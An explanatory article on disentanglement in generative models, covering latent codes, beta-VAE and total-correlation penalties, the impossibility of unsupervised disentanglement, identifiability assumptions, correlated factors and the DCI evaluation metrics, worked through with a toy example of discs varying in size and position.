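# Disentangled latent controls in generative models and what makes a factor of variation usable

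## Latent spaces, factors of variation and disentanglement

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Many such models start from a list of numbers, called a latent code, which a part of the model called the generator converts into an output. The latent space is the space of all possible codes. Changing the numbers usually changes the output in several ways at once. For example, a face may grow older, turn to the left and acquire glasses. Research on disentangled latent controls aims for codes in which each number, or each direction through the latent space, changes one recognisable property and leaves the rest alone, so that a person could set that property with a slider. This separation is usually called disentanglement, and its absence is called entanglement.

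### Codes, encoders and generators

Many models also have an encoder, a network that maps an input such as an image to its latent code. An autoencoder joins an encoder to a generator, here called a decoder, and learns by compressing each training image into a short code and rebuilding the image from it. An autoencoder that rebuilds images well may still generate poor new ones. As lecturers at MIT (2026) explain, the reconstruction error does not constrain how the codes spread through the latent space, so a code picked at random may fall in a region where the decoder was not trained.

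Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each number in the code, the encoder returns a mean and a spread instead of a single value. During training, the model draws a code from these distributions and decodes it. The training objective rewards a close match with the original image and penalizes distributions that stray from a fixed one, the prior, which is normally an independent bell curve for each number. Decoding a code drawn from the prior produces a new image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) noted in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that most attempts to learn disentangled codes without labels had started from VAEs.

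In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, and a discriminator estimates the probability that each real or generated image it receives is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's estimates for generated images. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the ideal case, in which training settles when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator always outputs one half. Actual neural networks are not guaranteed to reach that point. Because a GAN has no encoder, getting a code for a real photograph requires searching for one that reproduces it.

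To train a diffusion model, random noise is added to an image in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until an image emerges. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses well beyond images, including protein design and weather forecasting. In the basic version, the starting noise contains as many numbers as the image itself, which makes it hard to control with sliders.

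Most current systems for images, sound and video therefore combine two of these ideas. Sander Dieleman's essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes training an autoencoder, freezing it, and then training a diffusion model (or, less often, a model that predicts one piece at a time) on its codes. An encoder might turn a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with eight numbers at each, 24 times fewer numbers than the picture holds. Older VAEs squeezed the whole image into one list, where a single number could plausibly control something like a smile. The grids instead look like small, noisy, miscoloured copies of the image, and Dieleman calls them "advanced pixels". Each position mostly records what lies at that spot, so there is no obvious single number for, say, an object's size. Diffusion has almost entirely replaced GANs for the basic task of generating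 media, and anyone looking for sliders in a recent image model has to work with codes of this kind.

### Factors of variation

A factor of variation is a property in which examples differ, such as size, pose, tempo or formality. Artificial datasets come with a list of these factors. In Shapes3D, a common test set described in *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), rendered scenes differ only in the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. This list is complete because a programmer wrote it before rendering the scenes. Photographs and recordings come with no such list, so someone has to draw one up.

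People list the factors of variation differently. Wang and colleagues discuss a picture of a swinging pendulum and a light, in which the light's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow's position and length. An illustrator may well want to control the shadow's length separately, but a physicist would leave it off the list because it is a consequence of the other two factors.

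In a toy example, each image is 256 pixels wide and shows one disc. The discs differ only in size and horizontal position. The radius averages 40 pixels, and the centre averages pixel 128, the middle of the image. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and they are independent. The variables s and p measure size and position in standard deviations from their means, so s = 1 means a radius of 50 pixels and p = 1 means a centre at pixel 138.

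One possible code, the aligned code, consists of s and p themselves. Raising its first number by one makes the average disc grow from a radius of 40 to 50, and the centre stays put. The rotated code is the same code turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (s + p)/√2 and b₂ = (p − s)/√2

Raising b₁ by one turns the average disc into a larger one, with a radius of 47, and moves its centre right to pixel 135. Raising b₂ by one shrinks the radius to 33 and also moves the centre to 135, so each number changes both factors. The two codes still produce the same images with the same frequency, because two independent, normally distributed variables of equal variance remain so after a rotation. Locatello and colleagues proved a far more general result. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many thoroughly mixed codes fit the data equally well, and a method that uses only the images has no basis for choosing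 among them.

But the rotated code is entangled only with respect to size and position. Raising b₁ by one moves the disc's right edge from pixel 168 to 182 and leaves the left edge at 88, while raising b₂ by one moves only the left edge. For a person fitting discs between two posts, the natural factors are the left and right edges, which the rotated code separates perfectly and the aligned code mixes.

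The same thing happened in a real model. In the thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), Hadi Vafaii trained a type of VAE on simulated optic flow, the pattern of motion that reaches the eye as an observer and nearby objects move. Some latent variables seemed badly entangled because they carried equal information about every component of the observer's velocity along the coordinate axes. When Vafaii described the same velocities by speed and direction, those variables turned out to encode speed regardless of direction. The disentanglement score rose from about 0.38 to about 0.81 with no change to the model, because such scores depend on which factors the evaluator chooses. As Vafaii notes, an animal steering itself picks a direction and a speed, so the second description may be the better one for a brain.

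### Definitions of disentanglement

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave the intuitive account that most later work starts from. They mainly wanted better inputs for classifiers and other predictors, rather than controls for generating images. They argued that real data arise from many interacting sources. A photograph depends on the lights and on the shapes and materials of the objects, and a shadow can look like an edge. Different sources tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next, so a good representation should separate them. Invariant features, by contrast, are made insensitive to some kinds of variation, which discards information, and one seldom knows beforehand what information a later task will need. They therefore advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical.

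The strict version of disentanglement ties each factor to one number. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) define a disentangled representation as one in which single units of the code respond to changes in single factors and are relatively insensitive to the others. If the factors are size and position, the aligned disc code meets this definition and the rotated code does not. In a test case similar to the discs, they trained an ordinary VAE on images of a blurred blob that differed only in its horizontal and vertical position. The model spread these two factors over four numbers. A small change in one number usually shifted the blob slightly, but at certain points the blob jumped, or two blobs appeared. A VAE with a much heavier penalty for departing from the prior used only two numbers and moved the blob smoothly. Entanglement in a trained network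 can therefore be much messier than a rotation, which simple arithmetic would undo.

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) observes that the strict definition of disentanglement, in which one number represents each factor, often applies only to toy datasets whose factors are known in advance. *L-VAE* (2025) lists various other definitions in use.

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) tried to define disentanglement through transformations instead of a list of factors. They call a change a symmetry if it leaves an object's identity intact, such as moving it or recolouring it. Symmetries that combine and reverse form what mathematicians call a group, and a group may split into subgroups that act independently, for instance horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A code is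 disentangled with respect to such a split if it divides into parts, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays fixed under all the others. A part may contain several numbers. Some intuitive factors fail this test. Rotations about three axes do not split, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from the reverse order, so no code can separate them. The definition also doesn't require the parts to line up with the code's coordinate axes, so on a literal reading the rotated disc code passes, since its diagonal directions change size alone and position alone. The definition still depends on the describer, who now chooses the split instead of listing the factors. Higgins and colleagues point out that a code with one part for colour and one for position is disentangled if position counts as a single factor and entangled if horizontal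 and vertical position count as two.

### Reading a factor and controlling it

These definitions mix two questions that need separate answers: whether someone can read a factor's value from the code, and whether changing the code changes only that factor in the output. The first concerns the encoder, which maps images to codes, and the second concerns the generator, which maps codes to images.

Size can be read from the rotated disc code without loss, as (b₁ − b₂)/√2. A probe, meaning a small predictor trained on frozen codes, would learn that formula and score perfectly. But if a user had one slider for b₁ and one for b₂, neither would set the size on its own. A slider that raises b₁ and lowers b₂ by equal amounts would fix this.

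A number can track one factor perfectly and still change another when used as a slider. The anchored code, a third code for the discs, has c₁ = s and c₂ = p − s. As in the aligned code, c₁ is the size and does not depend on position, but c₂ now records the left edge. If a user raises c₁ by one and keeps c₂ fixed, the left edge stays in place, so the radius grows from 40 to 50 and the centre shifts from 128 to 138, as when a picture is resized by dragging its right-hand side. Reading the size requires only c₁, but the effect of changing c₁ depends on what the other numbers hold fixed.

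Whether a unit counts as disentangled can therefore depend on how the definition is worded. The unit c₁ fully meets the criterion of Burgess and colleagues because it responds only to size. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives the reverse condition as one characteristic of disentangled codes, that a change in one number of the code corresponds to a change in one factor, and c₁ does not meet it.

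Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, turned the difference into two checks on a generator. A number is *consistent* with size if the generated object's size never changes while that number is fixed, even when the other numbers vary. It is *restricted* to size if changing it alone changes nothing except size. To test either property formally, one generates pairs of images that share the fixed part of the code, measures the relevant factors in both with a perfect measuring device, and requires the expected squared difference to be zero. Disentanglement means passing both checks. In the anchored code, c₁ is consistent with size but not restricted to it, while c₂ is restricted to position but not consistent with it. These results go together because, as Shu and colleagues prove, consistency of one part of a code is equivalent to restrictiveness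 of the remainder. They also prove that if every number is consistent with its own factor, the whole code is disentangled. Neither check requires a monotone response, in which moving a slider one way always moves the property the same way.

They also define corresponding checks for an encoder, which use a perfect renderer instead of a perfect measuring device. Their proofs cover both generators and encoders, but their experiments measure only the encoder. This is because synthetic datasets come with a perfect renderer, while a perfect measuring device for generated images is much harder to obtain. For the same reason, the wider evidence leans towards reading factors from images.

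A generative model's encoder can separate attributes that its decoder does not let users control, as Pati and Lerch (2021) found with music in *Is Disentanglement enough?* They define controllability as the ability to "selectively, independently, and predictably manipulate" attributes of the output. They trained VAEs on two-bar melodies composed by an algorithm, and used labels to tie each attribute, such as scale or rhythm, to one number. Even with these labels, and although the encoder separated the attributes clearly under all three training methods, changing an attribute's number did not always change the output as intended. With one method, moving the number for scale left the scale unchanged. With another, the part of the latent space they plotted for rhythm yielded only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, in a different order from the one the encoder used. Pati and Lerch then decoded 10,000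 points sampled from each latent space. Averaged over attributes, between 24% and 54% of the melodies had a valid value, depending on the method. They attribute the failures to holes, regions of the latent space where the decoder's behaviour is unpredictable. Short artificial melodies are a narrow test, and a stronger decoder might fill some of the holes.

Conversely, a GAN can have a direction in its latent space that reliably ages a face, but because it has no encoder, it provides no way to infer the age of a face in a photograph. Part of a code may also not contain what its label suggests. Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, probed several music models whose designers had divided the code into parts with names such as "structure" and "timbre", and found that the contents did not consistently match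 the names.

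## Training a generator to separate its factors

### The β-VAE

Irina Higgins and colleagues published the β-VAE in 2017. It is an ordinary VAE with one weight changed, and it is trained without labels. The idea had appeared a year earlier in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), which was inspired by the hypothesis that the brain's visual pathway removes redundancy from what the eye delivers. Burgess and colleagues' heavily penalized VAE, which learned a separate number for each of a blob's two coordinates, was a β-VAE.

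Training maximizes this quantity, averaged over all training images:

log p(x|z) − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is an image and q(z|x) is the distribution the encoder returns for it. For a code z drawn from that distribution, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image, so log p(x|z) is high when the rebuilt image is close to the original. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z). Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and the β-VAE uses a larger value.

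In effect, the penalty on a number grows with the information that number carries about the image. In the toy example of discs that vary in size and position, suppose one number records the size and the encoder adds noise with standard deviation σ to it. If the noisy values for the whole collection follow the prior, the penalty for that number averages −log₂ σ bits per image. Noise of 0.1, which makes the radius uncertain by about one pixel, gives a penalty of 3.3 bits. A number that carries no information about the image has no penalty.

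Recording both size and position this precisely takes 6.6 bits, which becomes a penalty of 26.6 bits when β is 4. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to increase the noise. If the reconstruction error rises with the square of the noise, the best σ is proportional to √β, so going from β = 1 to β = 4 doubles the uncertainty about the radius. If a factor changes very few pixels, encoding it at any precision may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, and the model then stops encoding it. This is why β-VAEs tend to produce blurry images that lack detail.

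### Splitting the penalty: FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the benefit and the cost to different parts of the penalty. One part is the mutual information I(x;z), the amount that a code reveals about its image. Penalizing it removes information that the decoder needs. The rest is the distance between the prior and q(z), the distribution of all the codes pooled over the dataset. Since the prior treats the numbers in a code as independent, reducing this distance makes them more independent of one another, which was the aim. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the pooled part further:

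average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The sum at the end only keeps each number's distribution close to its own bell curve. TC(z) is the total correlation, the distance between q(z) and the distribution the same numbers would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when the numbers are independent.

The total correlation of two normally distributed numbers with correlation ρ is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. In the anchored code for the discs (size and left edge), the correlation is −0.71, so the total correlation is half a bit. The aligned code (size and position) and the rotated code (right edge and left edge) both have a total correlation of zero. A penalty on total correlation therefore penalizes the anchored code but does not distinguish between the other two.

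Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Calculating the total correlation exactly would require the codes of the whole dataset at every step, so they estimate it with a discriminator, an idea borrowed from GANs. They take a batch of codes and shuffle each number separately across the batch, so that the size from one image may end up next to the position from another. This removes any dependence between the numbers. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and they compute the estimate from its outputs. The estimates were consistently too low, but training on them still reduced the true value.

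On dSprites, a set of 737,280 small images of simple shapes, FactorVAE reached an average disentanglement score of about 0.82 out of 1, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 against 3,570). Neither method reliably captured shape type in dSprites, which has three discrete values and is poorly represented by a continuous variable.

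The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues raises the weight on only the total correlation term of the KL divergence. Its objective is equivalent to FactorVAE's, but it needs no discriminator because it estimates the total correlation directly from each batch.

Kim and Mnih warned that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for separating independent factors. If every number in the code were pure noise, the total correlation would be zero, but the code would be useless.

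### InfoGAN, and what followed

A GAN's generator can learn to ignore parts of its input. InfoGAN (2016) sets aside a few input numbers, usually written c, and rewards mutual information between c and the generated image, so that changing c visibly changes the image. In practice, this means training an extra network to recover c from the image. GANs do not reconstruct images, so InfoGAN does not sacrifice reconstruction quality, but training was often unstable.

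Kim and Mnih tested a stabilized version of InfoGAN on dSprites, with four continuous inputs and a three-way switch meant for shape. In the best run the model learned only the size, and it used the switch for information about position. They had not tuned the architecture much, and InfoGAN may be sensitive to it. InfoGAN also has a problem in principle. Mutual information does not change when one code is converted into another without loss, so the aligned, rotated and anchored disc codes would all earn the same reward.

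These methods are now mainly of historical interest, although β-VAE and β-TCVAE still serve as baselines. Some recent work has extended the total correlation penalty. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines it with discrete codes, in which each number takes one of a fixed set of learned values. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) penalizes dependence between groups of numbers but lets the numbers within a group depend on one another. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) splits the total correlation again, group by group. More effort has gone into how a method could choose between the aligned and the rotated code, a question that all of these penalties leave open.

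### Why images alone cannot settle the code

The probability of each image depends on the distribution of the codes and on the generator. Let g be the generator that draws a disc from its size s and position p. The joint density of s and p is exp(−(s² + p²)/2)/2π, which depends only on s² + p². For the rotated code,

b₁² + b₂² = ((s + p)² + (p − s)²)/2 = s² + p²

and a rotation does not stretch the plane, so b₁ and b₂ have exactly the same density as s and p. A generator that turns b₁ and b₂ back into s and p before applying g therefore produces every picture with the same probability as g itself.

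Suppose one programmer makes pictures of discs by drawing a random size and position, another does so by drawing random left and right edges, and their datasets are indistinguishable however many pictures they make. A method trained only on the pictures must return the same code for both datasets, so that code is entangled with respect to at least one programmer's factors.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to any independent factors that have a density, whether or not they are normally distributed. If the factors are uniformly distributed, for example, one can make each one normal by matching percentiles, rotate them together, and convert back. Every angle of rotation gives a different code, and almost all of these codes mix every factor into every number in the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*,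 add that even infinite data would not help.

The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary generators, so it does not rule out success on real images. Real data have structure, and a training method may have built-in preferences, called inductive biases, that happen to match it. Experiments were needed to show whether the biases of existing methods were good enough.

### The experiment with 12,000 models

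Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They compared six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, each at six penalty strengths. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had the same architecture and a code of ten numbers.

The six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

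High variance between runs matters more because good runs are hard to recognize. Reconstruction error, the size of the penalty and the estimated total correlation were all poor guides to which models had separated the factors. Settings chosen with labels on one dataset also transferred poorly. On a different dataset, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a new seed on the same dataset. When a different score was used as well, the figure fell to 54.9%, not much better than chance.

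The study also found that stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the sampled code, which includes the encoder's noise, less correlated. But most users take the encoder's mean as the code, and the correlations between the mean's dimensions generally grew as the penalty got stronger, except in a method that penalizes those correlations directly.

These results come from one architecture and mostly artificial images, and other penalty strengths might have changed the ranking. Still, a team without labels could not have known which of its models to keep.

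### Labels, pairs and auxiliary variables

A few labels can be enough to recover a factor from the code. In the disc example, size is a weighted sum of b₁ and b₂, so two discs of known size determine the two weights, unless one disc's code is a multiple of the other's. Real codes are noisy and nonlinear and need more labels, but often far fewer than training a model from scratch.

Pairs of images that differ in few factors can replace labels. If two discs have the same position and different sizes, both b₁ and b₂ differ between them, while only one number differs in the aligned code. Training a model to encode each pair with few differences therefore favours the aligned code. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm of this kind, Ada-GVAE, which encodes both images and compares their codes number by number.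 It treats the numbers that differ most as changed, averages the others so that both images share them, and then trains with the β-VAE objective. Neighbouring frames in a video of a moving robot arm can supply such pairs.

Pairs of discs that share a size do not rule out the anchored code, because they differ in only one of its two numbers, the left edge. Pairs that share a position do rule it out, because changing a disc's size at a fixed position changes both numbers.

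An auxiliary variable is something recorded alongside each image, such as the time, the place or the instrument. Suppose two machines make the discs, and the spread of sizes is twice as large on the second as on the first, while positions vary equally on both. On the second machine the variances of size and position no longer match, so the rotated code's two numbers, b₁ and b₂, are correlated there, though they are independent on the first. The aligned code's numbers are independent on both machines. Data from either machine alone would leave a tie between an aligned code and a mixed one. The identifiable VAE (2020) applies this idea by letting the prior depend on the auxiliary variable.

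*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts such methods by the data they require. Observational data are images collected without changing any factor. Interventional data come from a system in which someone has changed how a factor behaves, and counterfactual data show the same scene with one factor changed. The last two kinds support stronger conclusions but are harder to collect, and may be impossible to collect for factors such as a person's age or sex.

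### Assumptions about the generator

Another way to choose among models that fit the data equally well is to assume something about how factors act on the image. Several identifiability results from 2025 and 2026 rely on such assumptions. They are proofs that, under those assumptions, a model that fits the data must recover the true factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

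*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by the parts of the output they affect. In the strictest version, no pixel responds to two factors, as when each factor controls a different object and the objects never overlap. The learned factors match the true ones if the true and learned generators both have this property and are smooth and locally reversible, and if no factor splits into smaller ones that also have the property. The factors need not be statistically independent. A weaker version allows shared pixels, as with shadows and partly hidden objects, provided that no factor's set of pixels contains another's. But the learned generator must then also have no more links between input numbers and pixels than the true one, and its pattern of links must be consistent with the true pattern. The discs satisfy neither version, because every pixel that changes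 when a disc moves slightly also changes when it grows.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a condition that does fit the discs. They assume that the factors have orthogonal effects, meaning that multiplying the small change one factor makes to each pixel by the change another makes, then adding up the products, gives zero. Equivalently, the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of these changes, has orthogonal columns. If the discs have slightly blurred edges, growing a disc brightens its whole rim, while moving it right brightens the right half of the rim and darkens the left half, so the products cancel. In the rotated code, b₁ pushes the right edge out and b₂ pulls the left edge in, but b₁ also raises the top of the disc and b₂ lowers it. Those products do not cancel, so the rotated code does not meet the condition.

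Orthogonality alone does not determine a unique set of factors. The position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by x and y or by distance and angle from the centre, and the factors have orthogonal effects in both descriptions. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of factor values be possible. On the field, x and y meet this requirement but distance and angle do not, because the largest distances occur only at the corners. For the seats in a curved section of a stadium, the same rule would favour distance and angle.

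Their main theorem requires both assumptions, along with a bounded range for the factors, a smooth and invertible generator, and a technical condition that rules out interactions visible only when several factors change together. It allows the factors to be correlated. A companion result covers independent factors, at most one of which may be normally distributed. Neither result contradicts the impossibility theorem, which places no restrictions on the generator.

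The theory was tested with normalizing flows, models that turn noise into data through reversible steps. Across 720 models trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, ordinary flows fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Flows trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects came much closer to recovering them, and did about as well on dependent factors as on independent ones.

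The theory also helps to explain why VAEs sometimes succeed at disentangling. In a standard VAE, the encoder adds independent noise to each latent number, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the generator to give the numbers orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues replaced that noise with a more flexible kind and changed nothing else. The average on one common disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D.

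The disc example suggests that this push can be weak. For a blurred disc, a small error in the radius adds twice as much squared error to the image as an equal error in position, so it helps to record size more precisely. The aligned code can do this, but in the rotated code both numbers affect the image equally strongly and get the same noise. With small noise, the resulting saving is ½ log₂(1.125), or about 0.085 bits per image at β = 1, when the whole code may take six or seven bits. This small difference may partly explain why the random seed mattered so much in the large experiment.

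Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish whether retraining a model gives the same code from whether that code matches the real factors, two questions that earlier work often treated as one. They also accept approximate answers. If training fixes what the whole network outputs and the decoder never stretches or shrinks small distances by much, the codes from two training runs differ by little more than a rotation, reflection or shift. The closer the decoder comes to preserving distances, the smaller the remaining error.

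To match the real factors, the process that produced the data must also roughly preserve distances, reconstruction must be perfect, and the factors must be independent and not normally distributed. Independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method that looks for the rotation that makes a set of numbers as independent as possible, can then find the rotation that matches the real factors. Nelson and colleagues show that a square moving sideways preserves distances exactly, up to a constant, and that a square changing in both size and position does so approximately if both have limited ranges. The toy discs would also approximately preserve distances over similar ranges, but ICA would still fail on them because their size and position are normally distributed, whereas it would work if they were uniformly distributed.

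One simple method is to train a plain autoencoder with weight decay (a mild penalty on large weights) and then apply independent component analysis (ICA) to its codes. On four datasets, this averaged 0.65 on a measure of whether each number in the code holds a single factor, against 0.59 for the β-VAE, 0.58 for the β-TCVAE and 0.39 for the autoencoder without ICA. It did worse on whether each factor sits in a single number, scoring 0.40 against 0.55 for the β-VAE and 0.59 for the β-TCVAE, so a user might need several sliders to change one property. On photographs of a real robot arm, the β-TCVAE also scored higher on the first measure. The comparison used labels to help select the best models, so these figures are best cases.

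Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) address current text-to-image diffusion models in *Beyond the Black Box*. They model an image as a hierarchy in which a concept such as "bicycle" depends on a particular arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars, and they assume that each concept has few direct links to others. They prove that individual concepts are recoverable if the links are this sparse, the distributions are smooth, the internal features are rich enough to determine the image, and certain other conditions hold. These conditions are hard to check in a trained model.

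### Correlated factors

Most standard test datasets contain every combination of factors equally often. In real data, factors tend to be correlated, as body height and foot length are in Träuble and colleagues' example.

Suppose that larger discs tend to lie further to the right, with a correlation of 0.8 between size and position. The aligned code now has a total correlation of 0.74 bits, and a generator that used it with an independent prior would produce large discs on the left as often as on the right, unlike the data. The rotated code's two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, so after rescaling they match the prior exactly. The total correlation penalty now favours the rotated code by much more than the 0.085 bits by which orthogonality favours the aligned one. The rotated code is favoured overall over the aligned one once the correlation exceeds one third.

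Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if the true factors are dependent, the model's prior is independent, and a smooth reversible mapping connects the factors to the model's code, the model can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. Fitting the data better can therefore make the code worse as a set of controls.

"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" reports results from 4,260 models. Most used the same six methods as the large experiment, on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and a set of robot-arm images in which one pair of factors was correlated. The penalties in these methods did not overcome the correlation. In one test, the object's size in Shapes3D was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Even in the best-scoring of the 180 models, two of the code's numbers each mixed size and angle. One followed the main trend and the other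 followed the departures from it, much as the rotated disc code would.

Some of the entanglement was reversible. The models could still represent combinations of factors that were missing from their training data, so the mixing did not destroy the information. A small number of labels was enough to realign the entangled latent variables after training, and training on pairs of examples that share most of their factors also reduced the entanglement.

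The flows of Simon and colleagues handled dependent factors because they learned the prior along with the rest of the model, so the latent variables did not have to be independent. Their theory still assumes that every combination of factors is possible and that data are unlimited. A finite dataset may lack some combinations.

### Reserving part of the code for known factors

Scientists often know some of the factors behind their data and have measurements of them. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, designed Aux-VAE for this situation. It reserves the first few numbers of the latent code for the known factors, one each, and the rest can hold any mixture of whatever else the decoder needs.

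For each image, the prior on each reserved number is a very narrow normal distribution centred on the measured value of its factor. The objective also has three penalties. The first ties each reserved number to its own factor, the second discourages correlation between a reserved number and the other known factors, and the third discourages correlation between the free numbers and the known factors. All three use powers of the variables, so they account for some nonlinear relationships. Nothing restricts how the free numbers relate to one another.

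The third penalty helps prevent the problem in the anchored code, where the size slider also moves the disc. A free number that encoded the disc's left edge would be correlated with size, so the penalty pushes it towards encoding position instead.

The main test used simulated telescope images of galaxies, each with five known parameters: brightness, radius, two components of the distortion caused by gravity, and the amount of blur. With all five supplied, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 out of 1 on a disentanglement score that Ganguli and colleagues devised. IDVAE, an earlier method that also uses measurements, scored 0.65, and a β-VAE, which uses none, scored 0.48. With only the radius and the two distortion components supplied, Aux-VAE scored 0.94 and IDVAE 0.73. Starting from a sample galaxy, changing the reserved numbers one at a time changed the radius and the distortions as intended.

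Aux-VAE reconstructed images about as well as an ordinary VAE, even when it received only brightness and blur and had to encode the radius and distortions in the free numbers. IDVAE, which has no free numbers, reconstructed images less accurately in that case. To check which numbers mattered, Ganguli and colleagues added noise to one part of the code at a time for 1,000 test images. Noise in the free numbers made no difference when all five parameters were supplied, but it seriously damaged the reconstructions when only brightness and blur were supplied.

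The design needs a measurement for every training image. These values were exact because the galaxies were simulated, but real catalogues contain errors and gaps, and Ganguli and colleagues have yet to test the model on real observations. The disentanglement score measures how well the encoder's numbers track the parameters, but the evidence that the sliders work comes from looking at example images.

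## Measuring whether factors are separated

For years, people usually judged separation by changing one number in a code at a time and looking at the resulting images. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed calculating it instead, for datasets whose factors are known. Most people call their method DCI, after its scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

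### Predicting the factors from the code

The method uses a model trained on artificial images whose factor values are all known. The evaluator encodes each image and trains one probe per factor to predict that factor from the whole code. In the resulting table of importances, the entry Rᵢⱼ measures how much the probe for factor j relies on the i-th number in the code. If the probe is a lasso, a linear regression that pushes weak weights to zero, the importance is the size of the weight after all variables are scaled to the same spread. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance is the share of the trees' branching points that use that number.

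The disentanglement score works along the rows. Dividing each row by its total gives shares Pᵢⱼ that add up to one, and with K factors the score of number i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is the negative of the row's entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. The discs have two factors, size and position, so the logarithm is to base 2. A row of (1, 0) scores 1, and a row of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0. A number with importances of 0.9 for size and 0.1 for position has an entropy of 0.47 and scores only about 0.53, so even a little mixing lowers the score sharply. The overall score is an average of the rows, weighted by each row's share of the total importance, so numbers that no probe uses contribute little to it.

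Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and it is high when the probe for a factor relies on a single latent variable. Informativeness is the probes' prediction error, so lower is better.

Linear probes can predict both factors without error from any of the three disc codes, so the codes are equally informative. The aligned code (size and position) scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness. The rotated code scores 0 for both because each of its numbers matters equally to both factors.

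In the anchored code, c₁ is the disc's size and c₂ is the position of its left edge. The probe for size uses only c₁, but the probe for position has to add c₁ and c₂. After scaling, the row for c₁ is (1, 1) and the row for c₂ is (0, 1.41). So c₁ scores 0 even though it is exactly the size, and c₂ scores 1 even though it depends on both factors. These scores match how the two numbers behave as sliders, since changing c₁ changes both size and position, while changing c₂ changes only position. In this simple case, the probes' weights describe the sliders' effects, provided that the generator exactly undoes the encoder. A trained decoder may not, as Pati and Lerch's melodies show.

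Eastwood and Williams tried the framework on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot with five factors: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. They compared a VAE, a β-VAE, InfoGAN and principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear method, each with a ten-number code. With the lasso, InfoGAN scored 0.75 for disentanglement, the VAE 0.67, the β-VAE 0.66 and PCA 0.29. With the random forest, the scores were 0.91, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.50. Changing the probe moved each neural network's score by more than the networks differed from one another. It also reversed InfoGAN's rank on informativeness. Of the three networks, InfoGAN had the lowest error with the lasso (0.23, against 0.35 and 0.37 for the two VAEs) and the highest with the forest (0.13, against 0.09 and 0.10), because the VAEs held much of their information in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot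 recover.

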